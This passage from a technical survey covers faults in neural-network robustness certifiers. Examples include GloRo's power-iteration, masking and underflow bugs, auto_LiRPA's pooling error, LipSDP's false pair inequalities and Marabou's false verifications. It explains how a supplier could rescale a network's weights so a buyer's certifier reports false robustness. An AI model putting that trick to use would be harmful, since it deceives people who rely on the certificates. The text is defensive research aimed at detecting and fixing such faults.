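Programmers do this routinely, and it is harmless when the length is much larger than the constant. But if v has length 1, MᵀMv has length at most ‖M‖². For a layer with norm 10⁻⁵, that is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the constant, so the "normalised" vector has length at most 1/11. The next step shrinks it about tenfold again. Over repeated steps, the length settles at 1 − 10⁻⁹/‖M‖² if the norm is above about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and otherwise falls towards zero.

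Tobler and colleagues show the effect on a toy network whose first layer multiplies the input x by w = 10⁻⁵ and whose second layer has the weights 1 and −1, so the scores are wx and −wx. The first layer's norm is exactly 10⁻⁵, but GloRo's estimate was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶. This made the margin constant 1.89 × 10⁻⁵ when it should have been at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. The input x = 1 is exactly 1 away from the decision boundary, but the faulty constant gives it a certified radius of about 1.06. The input −0.05 lies inside that radius and belongs to the other class.

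The shrinking vector doesn't fully explain this, because ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ is the same for a short v as for a long one. The constant must also matter somewhere in the final ratio. The paper doesn't print that line of code, but one reconstruction fits the published number closely. Suppose the code computes

> estimate = √( ‖Mv‖² / (‖v‖² + 10⁻⁹) )

After four steps from a vector of length 1, ‖v‖ is 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, so ‖v‖² is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ and the constant is no longer negligible. This gives an estimate of 9.43457 × 10⁻⁶, compared with the published 9.434563 × 10⁻⁶. If this reading is right, a fifth step would lower the estimate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Running more steps is the usual fix when power iteration gives an underestimate, but here it would make the underestimate worse, so `refresh_iterates()` would not protect against it.

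### What the error does to an MNIST network

A layer with norm 10⁻⁵ is unusual, but anyone can make one without changing what the network computes. For any positive a, ReLU(az) equals a times ReLU(z), so halving all the weights in one layer (and its offsets, if it has any) and doubling the weights in the next leaves every score unchanged. The true Lipschitz constant also stays the same, because one factor in the product halves while another doubles.

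GloRo's constant changes. The library runs power iteration on every layer except the last, where it directly takes the difference between two rows of the matrix. If the shrunken layer is the second-to-last, its estimate eventually falls faster than the last layer's factor grows. A layer with norm 1 reaches the point where this happens after 15 halvings.

The small two-input network from the introduction to the Lipschitz certificate had a margin of 1.0 and L = 2, so its true radius was 0.5. Halving the first layer 20 times and doubling the last layer 20 times leaves the scores and the true L unchanged. But after this rescaling, four steps of the reconstructed code would put L at about 7 × 10⁻⁷, giving a certified radius of more than one million.

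Tobler and colleagues applied the trick to a real classifier. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust, then repeatedly halved and doubled its last two layers. GloRo reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for the modified network at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. But the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test points GloRo had certified. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can therefore be robust, which puts true robust accuracy at no more than 13.2%, and it may be lower because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

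Someone who knows the field would distrust the 98.42%. The library's own documentation lists 62.8% as its best result for this dataset and radius, and the certifier rejects only three of every 10,000 correctly classified images, which is implausibly few. But an adversary could presumably choose a milder rescaling that gives a believable 65%, although Tobler and colleagues demonstrate only the extreme case.

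### Tied scores pass at any radius (issue 9)

The second bug affects the score of ⊥, not the Lipschitz constants. This score should be the highest value of f_i(x) + εL_ij among the classes other than the predicted class j. The code computes this value for every class, then tries to exclude j by overwriting every entry whose original score equals j's with minus infinity. It should overwrite only the entry in position j.

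Usually only j has that score, and the two rules give the same result. When there is a tie for first place, the code also erases the most dangerous competitor, the one tied with j.

Tobler and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose scores are 0.9x and −0.9x. The margin changes by 1.8 per unit of x, so L = 1.8. At x = 0 the scores are [0, 0], and the usual tie-breaking rule picks the first class. With ε = 0.5 the calculation goes as follows:

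| Masking rule | Entry for class 0 | Entry for class 1 | Score of ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position (correct) | −∞ | 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| By value (GloRo) | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

Under the correct rule, ⊥ beats both classes and the network abstains. Under GloRo's rule, ⊥ can't win however large ε is, because the code has erased both entries that contain it. The network therefore certifies the input 0 at every radius, even though 0 lies on the decision boundary and any negative x changes the prediction.

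The example has only two classes, and the paper describes the fault for outputs in which all scores are equal. The masking rule implies that a partial tie is enough to produce a bad certificate at small radii. Suppose three classes score 3, 3 and 1, and L is 2 for every pair. The code masks both leading classes and computes ⊥ from the third as 1 + 2ε, so it certifies the input for every ε below 1. The margin between the first two classes is zero, so a correct check would reject the input at any radius.

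An adversary can exploit this only by controlling the input and, for the demonstrated attack, knowing the weights. Tobler and colleagues ran gradient descent on the input until all the scores were zero. This worked on their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Those networks have no offsets in their layers, so an all-zero input would also have made every score zero, without any search.

This method gives the attacker a certified output but no choice of class, because the prediction is always the first class when every score is zero. Exact ties are rare on natural images, so the bug probably has almost no effect on published certified accuracies. It matters most in a system that acts on a prediction whenever the output is not ⊥. Making the mask compare positions instead of values is a small change that fixes the bug.

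### A Lipschitz constant of zero

The remaining fault appears when weights are so small that floating-point numbers can't represent the results of calculations on them. The demonstration uses a single layer with the scores wx and −wx, where w is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. The true constant for the margin is 2w, or about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but GloRo computes 0.

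Tobler and colleagues attribute this to floating-point imprecision. The error probably arises when the Euclidean norm is computed, in the squaring step. The square of 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸ is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, but the smallest positive number in the format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square rounds to zero.

With L = 0, the test "margin greater than εL" only checks whether the margin is positive. The network passes it at any radius, although its decision boundary is at x = 0 and the true radius at any input is |x|. Their verified certifier returns 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the same network, which is extremely loose but valid.

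Nobody would train a useful network with weights like these, but the halving trick can also trigger this fault. If squaring is the cause, a layer with entries near 1 would need about 75 halvings before their squares round to zero, and the matching doublings would still fit easily in the 32-bit format. Removing the 10⁻⁹ from the normalisation would therefore not stop someone who kept halving.

The claim that this fault is inevitable seems a little too strong. Dividing a matrix by its largest entry before squaring anything, then multiplying the result by that entry, would prevent this particular zero. Smaller rounding errors would remain, and a bound that ignores them can still be slightly too low. Murray has since shown that a floating-point program can produce valid spectral-norm bounds if it tracks its rounding error.

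### Who is exposed

Each demonstration needs an adversary who chooses either the weights or the input. Someone who trains a network from a standard starting point, on their own data, is unlikely to run into any of the three faults by accident. It is also not obvious how training could lead to the normalisation bug. For a layer with norm near 1, the added constant changes the vector's length by about one part in a billion, which gives gradient descent practically no signal. On three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with GloRo's own robust training method, the library's certified accuracy was within about a quarter of a percentage point of the verified figure.

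They also claim that an adversary who controls only the initial weights can cause false certificates even after the victim has run GloRo's robust training. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from the toy networks, with two training examples chosen so that the weights would not move. In the network with the smallest weights, both the scores and the gradients round to zero, so 100 epochs of training change nothing. They evaluated the MNIST network right after rescaling it, with no training in between. On ordinary data, a common optimiser such as Adam at first moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, often about 0.001, and one such step could move a layer out of the range where the bug occurs. A rescaled starting point may still cause false certificates after real training, but nobody has shown that it does.

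The users at risk are those who check a stranger's finished model with this code. The library makes this easy, since its constructor takes an existing model and a radius and returns a GloRo Net. A seller, or an entrant in a public ranking, could supply an ordinary network with rescaled layers, and the buyer's or organiser's own copy of GloRo would produce the false figure. The network's accuracy on clean images would still be genuine. Users can at least print the result of the library's `lipschitz_constant()` method and look for values close to zero, although a careful adversary would avoid such obvious values.

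Tobler and colleagues still conclude that the implementation is sufficient for training, and that a verified certifier should check the outputs of the resulting networks in safety- and security-critical uses. This is reasonable, since training with an invalid bound can still produce a good network.

There is no clear public evidence that the developers have fixed the two reported bugs. The paper mentions the reports but no reply. The latest release on the package index is version 1.1.1, and Leino and colleagues mention neither bug in its documentation. That release probably predates the reports, since its uploader used 2022 versions of Python and the packaging tool. The source repository has changed more recently. OpenTrain, an automated index of research code, dates the last update to 7 August 2025 but doesn't describe what changed. That is almost four months after Tobler, Syeda and Murray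 (2025) released their own code as *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"*. Because the package index and the source repository may provide different code, anyone who installs GloRo should read the normalisation and masking lines in their own copy.

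## Other places where faults enter the computation

GloRo's three faults all affect the comparison between a margin and εL. Certified accuracy also depends on earlier steps, which set up the input region and bound each layer, and on later steps, in which a solver returns an answer and a script counts the certificates. Researchers have confirmed faults at several of these steps.

### The units of ε

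Papers usually state ε in pixel units, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, so 8/255 means eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The network's input is often on a different scale. CTBENCH (Mao et al.) normalises CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ, so a pixel change of ε becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input.

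One CIFAR-10 colour channel has a σ of about 0.247, so a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, should become 0.127 after normalisation. If the programmer builds the box around the normalised image but forgets to divide the radius by σ, it stays at 0.031. On the original pixel scale that is 0.031 × 0.247, or about 2/255, so the code certifies a quarter of the radius it claims.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. In CTBENCH, IBP has a certified accuracy of 35.28% at 8/255 and 55.99% at 2/255. A developer with this bug would train and certify at roughly the smaller radius, but report about 56% as the certified accuracy at 8/255. The six certified training methods in the benchmark all score between 32.59% and 35.41% at 8/255, so a gain of 21 points would look like a large advance. Natural accuracy would also rise, from about 49% to 67%, and that gain would be real because the network only had to be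 robust over a smaller region.

Testing on MNIST first wouldn't reveal the fault in this setup, because the benchmark applies no preprocessing to MNIST, so the faulty code is correct there. The opposite mistake, dividing by σ twice, makes the region about four times too wide. The bound is still valid for 8/255, but certified accuracy drops sharply, so the developer looks for the reason.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) documents an error in attack code that let changes to the image accumulate beyond the permitted 8/255. The error was found when a second implementation, which strictly tracked the size of the perturbation, failed to reproduce the results. The attack's authors acknowledged it in December 2024. Using too large a radius in an attack makes a defence look weaker than it is, whereas a certifier that uses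 too small a radius makes a network look more robust than it is.

### A pooling rule that assumed the default

Average pooling slides a window over an array and replaces the values under the window with their mean. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. ONNX's *AveragePool*, which defines the layer for a common exchange format, lists them as separate parameters. They are often equal in practice because PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, sets the stride to the kernel size when the programmer omits it, according to the description of its *Fix export for avg_pool with default stride*. The windows lie side by side when the two are equal and overlap when the stride is smaller.

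auto_LiRPA is a library that computes CROWN and similar bounds for PyTorch networks. The bounds are differentiable, so the same code can serve in a training loss and in a verifier. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found that the library assumed the stride and kernel size were equal in every average-pooling layer. When they weren't, it silently produced unsound results.

A constructed example shows how that can happen without an error message. Suppose three inputs a, b and c, each between −1 and 1, go through average pooling with a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 1, which gives p = (a + b)/2 and q = (b + c)/2. The margin is 1.75 + p + q. CROWN works backwards from the margin to the inputs, so the code has to spread each pooled value's coefficient over the inputs in its window.

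| Stride used by the code | Margin in terms of the inputs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.75 + 0.5a + b + 0.5c | −0.25 |
| 2 (assumed) | 1.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c | +0.25 |

In the second row, the code places q's window over c and a fourth input that doesn't exist, then drops the part that falls outside the array. The result has the right shape but gives a false certificate. For the margin 1.75 + p − q, the same mistake lowers the bound instead, from 0.75 to 0.25, so the direction of the error depends on the weights.

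Zhou and colleagues exposed the real fault with networks in which they had planted misclassified inputs that attacks fail to find. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, call auto_LiRPA for their bounds. On one pooling network with nine such inputs, depending on how the verifiers split the problem, α,β-CROWN falsely verified nine or six and NeuralSAT nine or three. Both also falsely verified the only such input in a second pooling network. On a third, with ten, neither falsely verified any, perhaps because the faulty bounds were still too loose to verify them.

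Two other verifiers, PyRAT and Marabou, returned no false results on these networks. Anyone who checked α,β-CROWN's results against NeuralSAT's would often have found that they matched, because both verifiers took their bounds from the same faulty code.

The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the fault using test cases from Zhou and colleagues, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Certificates from older versions need rechecking if the network has pooling layers whose stride differs from the kernel size. The fault probably affected few results in certified-training research, because most of these papers use the same seven-layer network, which has no pooling layers.

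### Batch normalisation changes the network being bounded

Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's value using a mean and standard deviation that change from batch to batch during training and are fixed afterwards. The network therefore computes a slightly different function at each training step, and a bound holds only for the network with the statistics used to calculate it.

Mao and colleagues found a mismatch between the natural and robust losses because the natural loss used statistics from the current batch, while the PGD attack and the robust loss typically used running averages from earlier batches. If a neuron's standard deviation is 0.5 in the current batch and 1 in the running average, normalizing with the batch value turns an interval of radius 0.1 into one of radius 0.2, while normalizing with the running average leaves it at 0.1. Each interval can be valid for its own version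 of the network, but a weighted sum of the two losses does not correspond to either version.

Some implementations therefore had to train on the robust loss alone. CTBENCH evaluates everything with the statistics of the current batch, so it can combine the natural and robust losses. At small radii, giving the natural loss some weight improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin.

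The other problem arises with gradient accumulation, a way to train on batches that don't fit in memory. The code processes a batch of, for example, 256 images in four parts and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. This should have the same effect as processing all 256 at once, but it doesn't when each part uses its own statistics, which are noisier because they come from only 64 images. CTBENCH avoids this by first running the whole batch through the network to get one set of statistics for every part.

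It is hard to say how much damage these faults did. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The CTBENCH implementation reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after further tuning. Mao and colleagues warn that these numbers don't separate the repair from the tuning, because the repair allows settings that were impossible before and the earlier figure was the best of three runs. In this one case, though, the repair alone seems to have made little difference.

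Batch normalisation with fixed statistics is a linear operation, so neither problem makes a correct verifier's final certificate false. But a certificate would be unreliable if the evaluation script left the network in training mode, because the function would then depend on the other images in the batch. CTBENCH replaces the running averages with statistics of the whole training population before testing, and a certificate computed before such a replacement would refer to a slightly different network.

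### A published theorem that was false

Code that follows its mathematical specification exactly can still give invalid bounds if the underlying theorem is wrong. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant using semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. LipSDP gives tighter bounds than multiplying spectral norms.

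The method starts from a property of ReLU, tanh and similar functions. If a neuron's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh in the same direction, and by no more than Δz. This can be written as

> Δh · (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP adds up these inequalities with non-negative weights and searches for the weights that give the smallest Lipschitz bound. The most accurate of its three variants also includes an inequality for every pair of neurons:

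> (Δh₁ − Δh₂) · ((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0.

The justification was that all the neurons use the same function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this isn't enough, because two neurons can be on different parts of that function. In their ReLU example, one neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while the other's rises from 0 to 1. The outputs change by 0 and 1, and the left side of the inequality is (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper uses an expression twice this size and prints −2 where these inputs give −3, but any negative value refutes the claim.)

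Their second example shows what this does to a Lipschitz bound. The network has two tanh neurons and computes

> f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which looks like a cosine curve near zero. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. When x changes, the inputs of both neurons change by the same amount, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ is always zero. The pair inequality then says that −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² is at least zero, which is only possible if both outputs change equally. Since f depends only on the difference between those outputs, LipSDP concludes that f never changes, and it accepts any positive number as a Lipschitz constant.

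| Method | Lipschitz bound for f |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 |
| LipSDP without pair inequalities | 1 |
| True constant | about 0.93 |
| LipSDP with pair inequalities | as close to 0 as one likes |

A certifier that divides the margin by the last of these would output an almost unlimited radius. The corrected method's bound here is only about 7% above the true constant.

The numerical results had not looked suspicious. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the most accurate variant gave values almost equal to a naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A valid and very tight method would produce that pattern, but so could an invalid method whose values were close to the true constant.

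The practical harm was probably limited, because the number of pair terms grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues called the full version impractical for large networks. Pauli and colleagues dropped the pair terms and built the corrected bound into a training procedure. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) leaves them out for the same reason. Anyone who uses a LipSDP implementation should check that it also omits the pair terms.

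### When the solver answers "infeasible"

Some verifiers use an external solver for the hardest part of the work, the search for a counterexample. They write the search as a list of constraints: the input lies within ε of the original, each layer's output is computed correctly from its input, and a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no set of values satisfies all the constraints, the solver returns "infeasible" and the verifier reports that the original input is robust. There may be no numerical margin bound to inspect.

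This went wrong for the verifier Marabou in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention mechanism. The benchmark had 100 CIFAR-10 images for each network, with a radius of 1/255. Its proposers had removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example and images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. Marabou reported all 200 remaining instances as verified.

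Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one, but the organisers had no list of correct answers. When tools disagreed, any tool that reported a counterexample had to supply it, and the organisers checked it by running the network. No participant found a counterexample on this benchmark, so no tool was penalised on it. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, discovered that Marabou's results were unsound.

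Brix and colleagues give a partial explanation. For these networks, Marabou computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The networks contain softmax functions and products of two computed quantities, which are harder to handle than linear layers. Gurobi could report "infeasible" on problems where counterexamples were expected. Either a solver error or a mistake in Marabou's constraints that excluded inputs they should have allowed would explain this.

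Zhou and colleagues later confirmed the fault on networks with known counterexamples. Marabou's 2023 version falsely verified 19 of 20 instances on two vision transformers and all ten on one tanh network, but none of the eight on another. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the cause remained unknown. The 2024 version made no false claims on the tanh networks and does not support the transformers. It is also unknown how many of the original 200 claims were false, because a network can be robust at an input even if the proof is invalid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark with planted counterexamples, so false claims there can be detected without relying on another tool.

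### Counting the results and exporting the network

Certified accuracy can be wrong even when the bound for every image is valid. Suppose a script divides the number of images that are both certified and correctly classified by the number correctly classified, instead of by the size of the test set. The IBP network from CTBENCH at 8/255 would then score 35.28/48.51, or 72.7%, about twice its real certified accuracy of 35.28%.

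That example is constructed, but real evaluation scripts do contain faults of this size. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines SABRE, a defence unrelated to the SABR training method. The SABRE paper, accepted at a leading security conference, reported that the defence reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Changing one line of the evaluation code raised the success rate to 100%. No bound was at fault, because SABRE's claim rested on attacks. The paper did contain a visible warning, since it reported higher accuracy under attack than without one. That shouldn't happen, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

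The network can also change after certification. Before deployment, developers often convert it to another format or compile it for specific hardware. *ProCerDCL* (2026) compares an MNIST network compiled with a faulty converter against the same network compiled with the repaired one. Over 30 test inputs, the fault reduced the radius the tool could certify by a median of 18%, because it changed the boundaries between the classes. These radii come from a probabilistic test that queries the network, so they are weaker evidence than a proof. A certificate computed before conversion might still hold afterward if it was loose enough, but this is not guaranteed. Rounding on the deployment hardware can cause a similar but smaller mismatch.

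| Stage | Fault | Direction of error | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input units | ε applied after normalisation (illustration) | Margin bound too high for the stated radius | Certified and natural accuracy both jump |
| Layer rule | auto_LiRPA took the pooling stride to equal the kernel size | Either way, depending on the weights | No warning, and two verifiers can agree |
| Network state | Mixed or partial batch statistics in training | Either way in the loss, none in a correct final check | Training may give a worse network |
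| Theorem | Pair inequalities in LipSDP | Lipschitz constant too small, so margin bound too high | Upper bound close to a naive lower bound |
| External solver | False "infeasible" answers in Marabou 2023 | False certificate with no margin to inspect | All 200 hard instances verified |
| Counting | Wrong denominator (illustration) | Bounds unaffected, published percentage too high | Certified accuracy far above comparable methods |
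| Export | Faulty converter | Certified radius may be too large for the deployed network | None in the published figure |

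## Why training and evaluation do not reveal a false bound

A developer building a certifier normally watches the training loss, checks the gradients, and measures certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. All four can look normal when the bound is false. The first three are computed without comparing the bound with the true worst case, and an attack exposes a false certificate only if it finds a counterexample.

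### The training loss

A falling loss shows that the optimiser can reduce the number the code computes, and that number can fall smoothly whether or not it bounds the worst-case loss. In the extreme case, a bug that sets ε to zero turns certified training into ordinary training, which has a lower loss and is easier to optimise. A developer who keeps whichever version of the code has the lower loss curve may therefore keep the faulty one.

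The loss curve is also hard to interpret because what the loss measures changes during training. Training usually starts with ε at zero, so early losses cover a smaller region than later ones. Mao and colleagues minimise the sum of the loss on clean images, the robust loss and some regularisation terms, and this total can fall while the robust loss stays the same. For one MNIST network, Leino and colleagues raised the weight on the robust term from 0.1 to 2 over 500 epochs (passes through the training set). With schedules like these, it is hard to tell whether a fault caused a jump or a plateau.

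### What a gradient check tests

A gradient check moves one weight by a small amount h in each direction, runs the code both times and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. The result should match the derivative from automatic differentiation. This finds errors in hand-written derivatives and places where the code accidentally cuts off the gradient. But both numbers come from the same function, so the check can't show whether that function computes what the theorem requires.

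Suppose a neuron computes wx, with w = −2 and x between 0.4 and 0.6. Its true minimum is −1.2. IBP computes the lower limit as wc − |w|r, where the centre c is 0.5 and the radius r is 0.1. A programmer who forgets the absolute value gets a different limit, and the check accepts both versions:

| | Correct code | Absolute value missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Derivative from automatic differentiation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
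| Finite difference with h = 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The correct code can even fail the finite-difference check when w is near zero. At w = 0.005, automatic differentiation gives 0.4 and the finite difference gives 0.45, because one of the two test points lies on the other side of the kink in |w|. The faulty code passes everywhere because it has no kink.

Code that deliberately stops the gradient also fails the check. In AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.spectral_norm*, a layer divides its weights by a power-iteration estimate but stops the gradient at that estimate. Automatic differentiation then treats the estimate as a constant, while a finite difference accounts for how the estimate changes with the weights. The resulting mismatch does not indicate whether the estimate is too low.

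### How optimisation can favour a fault

Gradient descent can make the bound more wrong, because doing so can lower the loss. The argument below is based on the formulas, not on a real training run.

The halving trick used against GloRo works with any factor a. Dividing one layer's weights by a and multiplying the next layer's by a changes neither the scores nor the product of the true norms. A loss that uses the correct product therefore stays the same whatever a is, so its gradient does not push the weights in this direction.

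Now suppose the code underestimates small norms by a larger fraction than large ones. An invented formula with this property returns n²/(n + 0.1) for a layer with norm n. The last column shows the radius the code would certify for a margin of 1. With the correct product, the radius would be 1 in every row.

| a | Norms of the two layers | True product | Computed product | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
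| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.125 and 8 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.82 |

The computed product falls as a grows, and the loss falls with it. At a = 1 the slope is zero because the errors in the two layers balance, but this point is a maximum, so a small imbalance in either direction is enough to start the descent. Training can then move the weights to where the bound is most wrong, without making the network more robust. Penalties on the weights push the other way. Mao and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which along this direction is smallest when the two layers have equal sums.

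GloRo's normalisation bug noticeably pushes training in this way only if a layer is already tiny. Under the reconstruction given earlier, with four steps from a vector of length 1, shrinking a layer of norm 10⁻⁵ by 1% and enlarging the last layer to match lowers the computed constant by about 0.9%.

Power iteration can create a similar incentive, depending on how the gradient passes through it. Leino and colleagues include the Lipschitz estimate in the forward pass, and training lowers it, so the gradient must reach the weights through the estimate. According to PyPI's *library for training globally-robust neural networks*, the package's network class is a subclass of the standard Keras model, so TensorFlow would differentiate the estimate along with everything else unless the code blocks it. The published description of GloRo doesn't specify whether the gradient passes through every iteration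 that produced the vector v or only through the final ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, with v held fixed. Another library for Lipschitz-constrained networks, deel-lip, offers both options, and its *deel.lip.normalizers module* documents the switch between them.

The choice matters when the iteration hasn't converged. In the earlier example with M = diag(2, 1), three steps from (0.01, 1) gave an estimate of 1.37 when the true norm was 2. The next table shows how fast the estimate changes with each entry of the matrix.

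| | Slope for the entry 2 | Slope for the entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True norm | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate, gradient through the final ratio only | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Estimate, gradient through all three steps as well | 1.78 | −2.19 |

The negative slope means that raising the smaller entry lowers the estimate, because v then turns more slowly towards the direction of greatest stretch. If that entry rises to 1.2, the estimate drops to 1.25 while the true norm stays at 2. Gradient descent that differentiates through all three steps would therefore make the underestimate worse. With v held fixed, descent shrinks both entries instead. Once v has converged, both methods give the correct slopes of 1 for the larger entry and 0 for the smaller.

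GloRo's training probably stays close to that converged case. Leino and colleagues used five or ten iterations per update in all but one of their runs and iterated to convergence after every epoch. The remaining run, on Tiny-ImageNet, used one iteration per update.

The available measurements also suggest that the effect is small. On the three normally trained networks of Tobler and colleagues, GloRo's code certified at most 30 more of the 10,000 test images than their verified certifier did. Some of these extra certificates are probably true, because the verified bounds are slightly loose. But these measurements cover only one library and fully connected ReLU networks, and a fault with a steeper slope could behave differently.

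### Certified accuracy as a guide

Certified accuracy rises when the network becomes more robust, when a valid bound gets tighter, and when a bound becomes invalid. The size of the rise can distinguish these causes only if it is implausibly large. When Mao and colleagues reimplemented and retuned existing methods, certified accuracy rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99% for plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 17.93% to 22.14% for CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Because a new implementation can plausibly beat an older figure by three or four points, an invalid bound that raised certified accuracy by that much would attract little attention.

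Developers also use certified accuracy to choose among training runs. Leino and colleagues used it to select the initialisation, the schedule for ε, the final learning rate and the number of epochs. This is normal practice, but it can favour runs that benefit from a fault in the certification code, even if no gradient reaches the fault.

Suppose one setting has a true certified accuracy of 60% and another has 58%, but a fault adds three points to the second figure only. The reported figures are then 60% and 61%, so the search picks the less robust network. Trying more settings makes this worse, since each one is another chance for the fault to produce the highest score.

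### What the totals can hide

If certified accuracy is higher than adversarial accuracy on the same images, at least one of them is wrong. The rescaled MNIST network that GloRo wrongly certified fails this test.

A small enough fault can pass a check that certified accuracy does not exceed accuracy under attack. Suppose a correct certifier would certify 6,441 of 10,000 images, and 6,769 stay correctly classified under attack. A fault could then add up to 328 false certificates without raising the certified total above 6,769.

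These are the actual totals for the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 64.41% and its adversarial accuracy is 67.69%, which leaves a gap of 3.28 points. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap is only 0.01 points, or a single image. Across their results, the gap depends heavily on the training method and the radius:

| Images between the two totals, out of 10,000 | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
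|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 78 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11 | 195 | 328 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | 77 | 61 |

The check is therefore strict for plain IBP and much weaker for the methods with the best certified accuracy at 2/255. With 328 false certificates, the MTL-IBP network would appear to have a certified accuracy of 67.69%, equal to its adversarial accuracy. A developer could easily conclude from this that the verifier had become nearly perfect.

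Even 328 is too low a limit if a fault also rejects images that a correct certifier would accept, because these rejections offset false certificates in the total. The MTL-IBP network classifies 7,882 clean images correctly, and the attack breaks 1,113 of them. All 1,113 could have false certificates, and the published totals would still be consistent. For IBP on MNIST at 0.1, the number is 60. These are limits on what the totals can rule out, and nothing suggests that the published results contain such errors.

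Lipschitz certificates tend to leave even more room for an unnoticed fault. For the networks of Leino and colleagues, the gap is 1,910 images (19.1 points) on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 and 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. They also compared their upper bounds on the global Lipschitz constant with lower bounds. On CIFAR-10 the upper bound was 15.8 and the lower bound was 11.0, so a fault could reduce the upper bound by 30% without contradicting the lower one. On Tiny-ImageNet the bounds were 12.5 and 5.9, so a fault could reduce the upper bound by more than half.

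Networks trained only against attacks are the extreme case. MN-BaB proved almost nothing for the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mao and colleagues. If someone announced a verifier that certified 60% of the test set on that network, the attack totals could not show that the claim was false.

### Attacking every certified image

Comparing the two results image by image is more informative. If the certifier accepts an image and the attack finds a misclassified input within ε of it, the certificate is false, whatever the totals are. This comparison would expose any of the 1,113 possible false certificates in the MTL-IBP example, because the attack has already succeeded on those images. It only requires keeping the individual results.

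The comparison still depends on the attack finding the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues planted 260 counterexamples in 26 small networks and trained the networks so that attacks would miss them. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, along with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, while the perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2, so an attack can easily step over the small region containing a counterexample.

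Ordinary networks aren't trained to hide counterexamples, so this 79% doesn't estimate how often attacks fail on them. But SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP all use PGD during training, which removes many of the counterexamples PGD can find. The ones that remain may be harder than average for PGD to find.

An attack can also share the certifier's mistake. If both read ε from one variable and the programmer forgot to convert it after normalising the images, the attack searches the same undersized region and finds no adversarial example. Mao and colleagues computed adversarial accuracy with PGD and a branch-and-bound attack from MN-BaB, the program that also produced their certificates. They used this combination because it was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on networks from certified training. But if MN-BaB represented the network or the input region incorrectly, the error would affect both its certificates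 and its attack, and only PGD could reveal it.

Even a perfect attack can't reveal an invalid bound on an image that is robust, because no counterexample exists. The same error may still produce a false certificate on another image.

### Hard cases have no answer key

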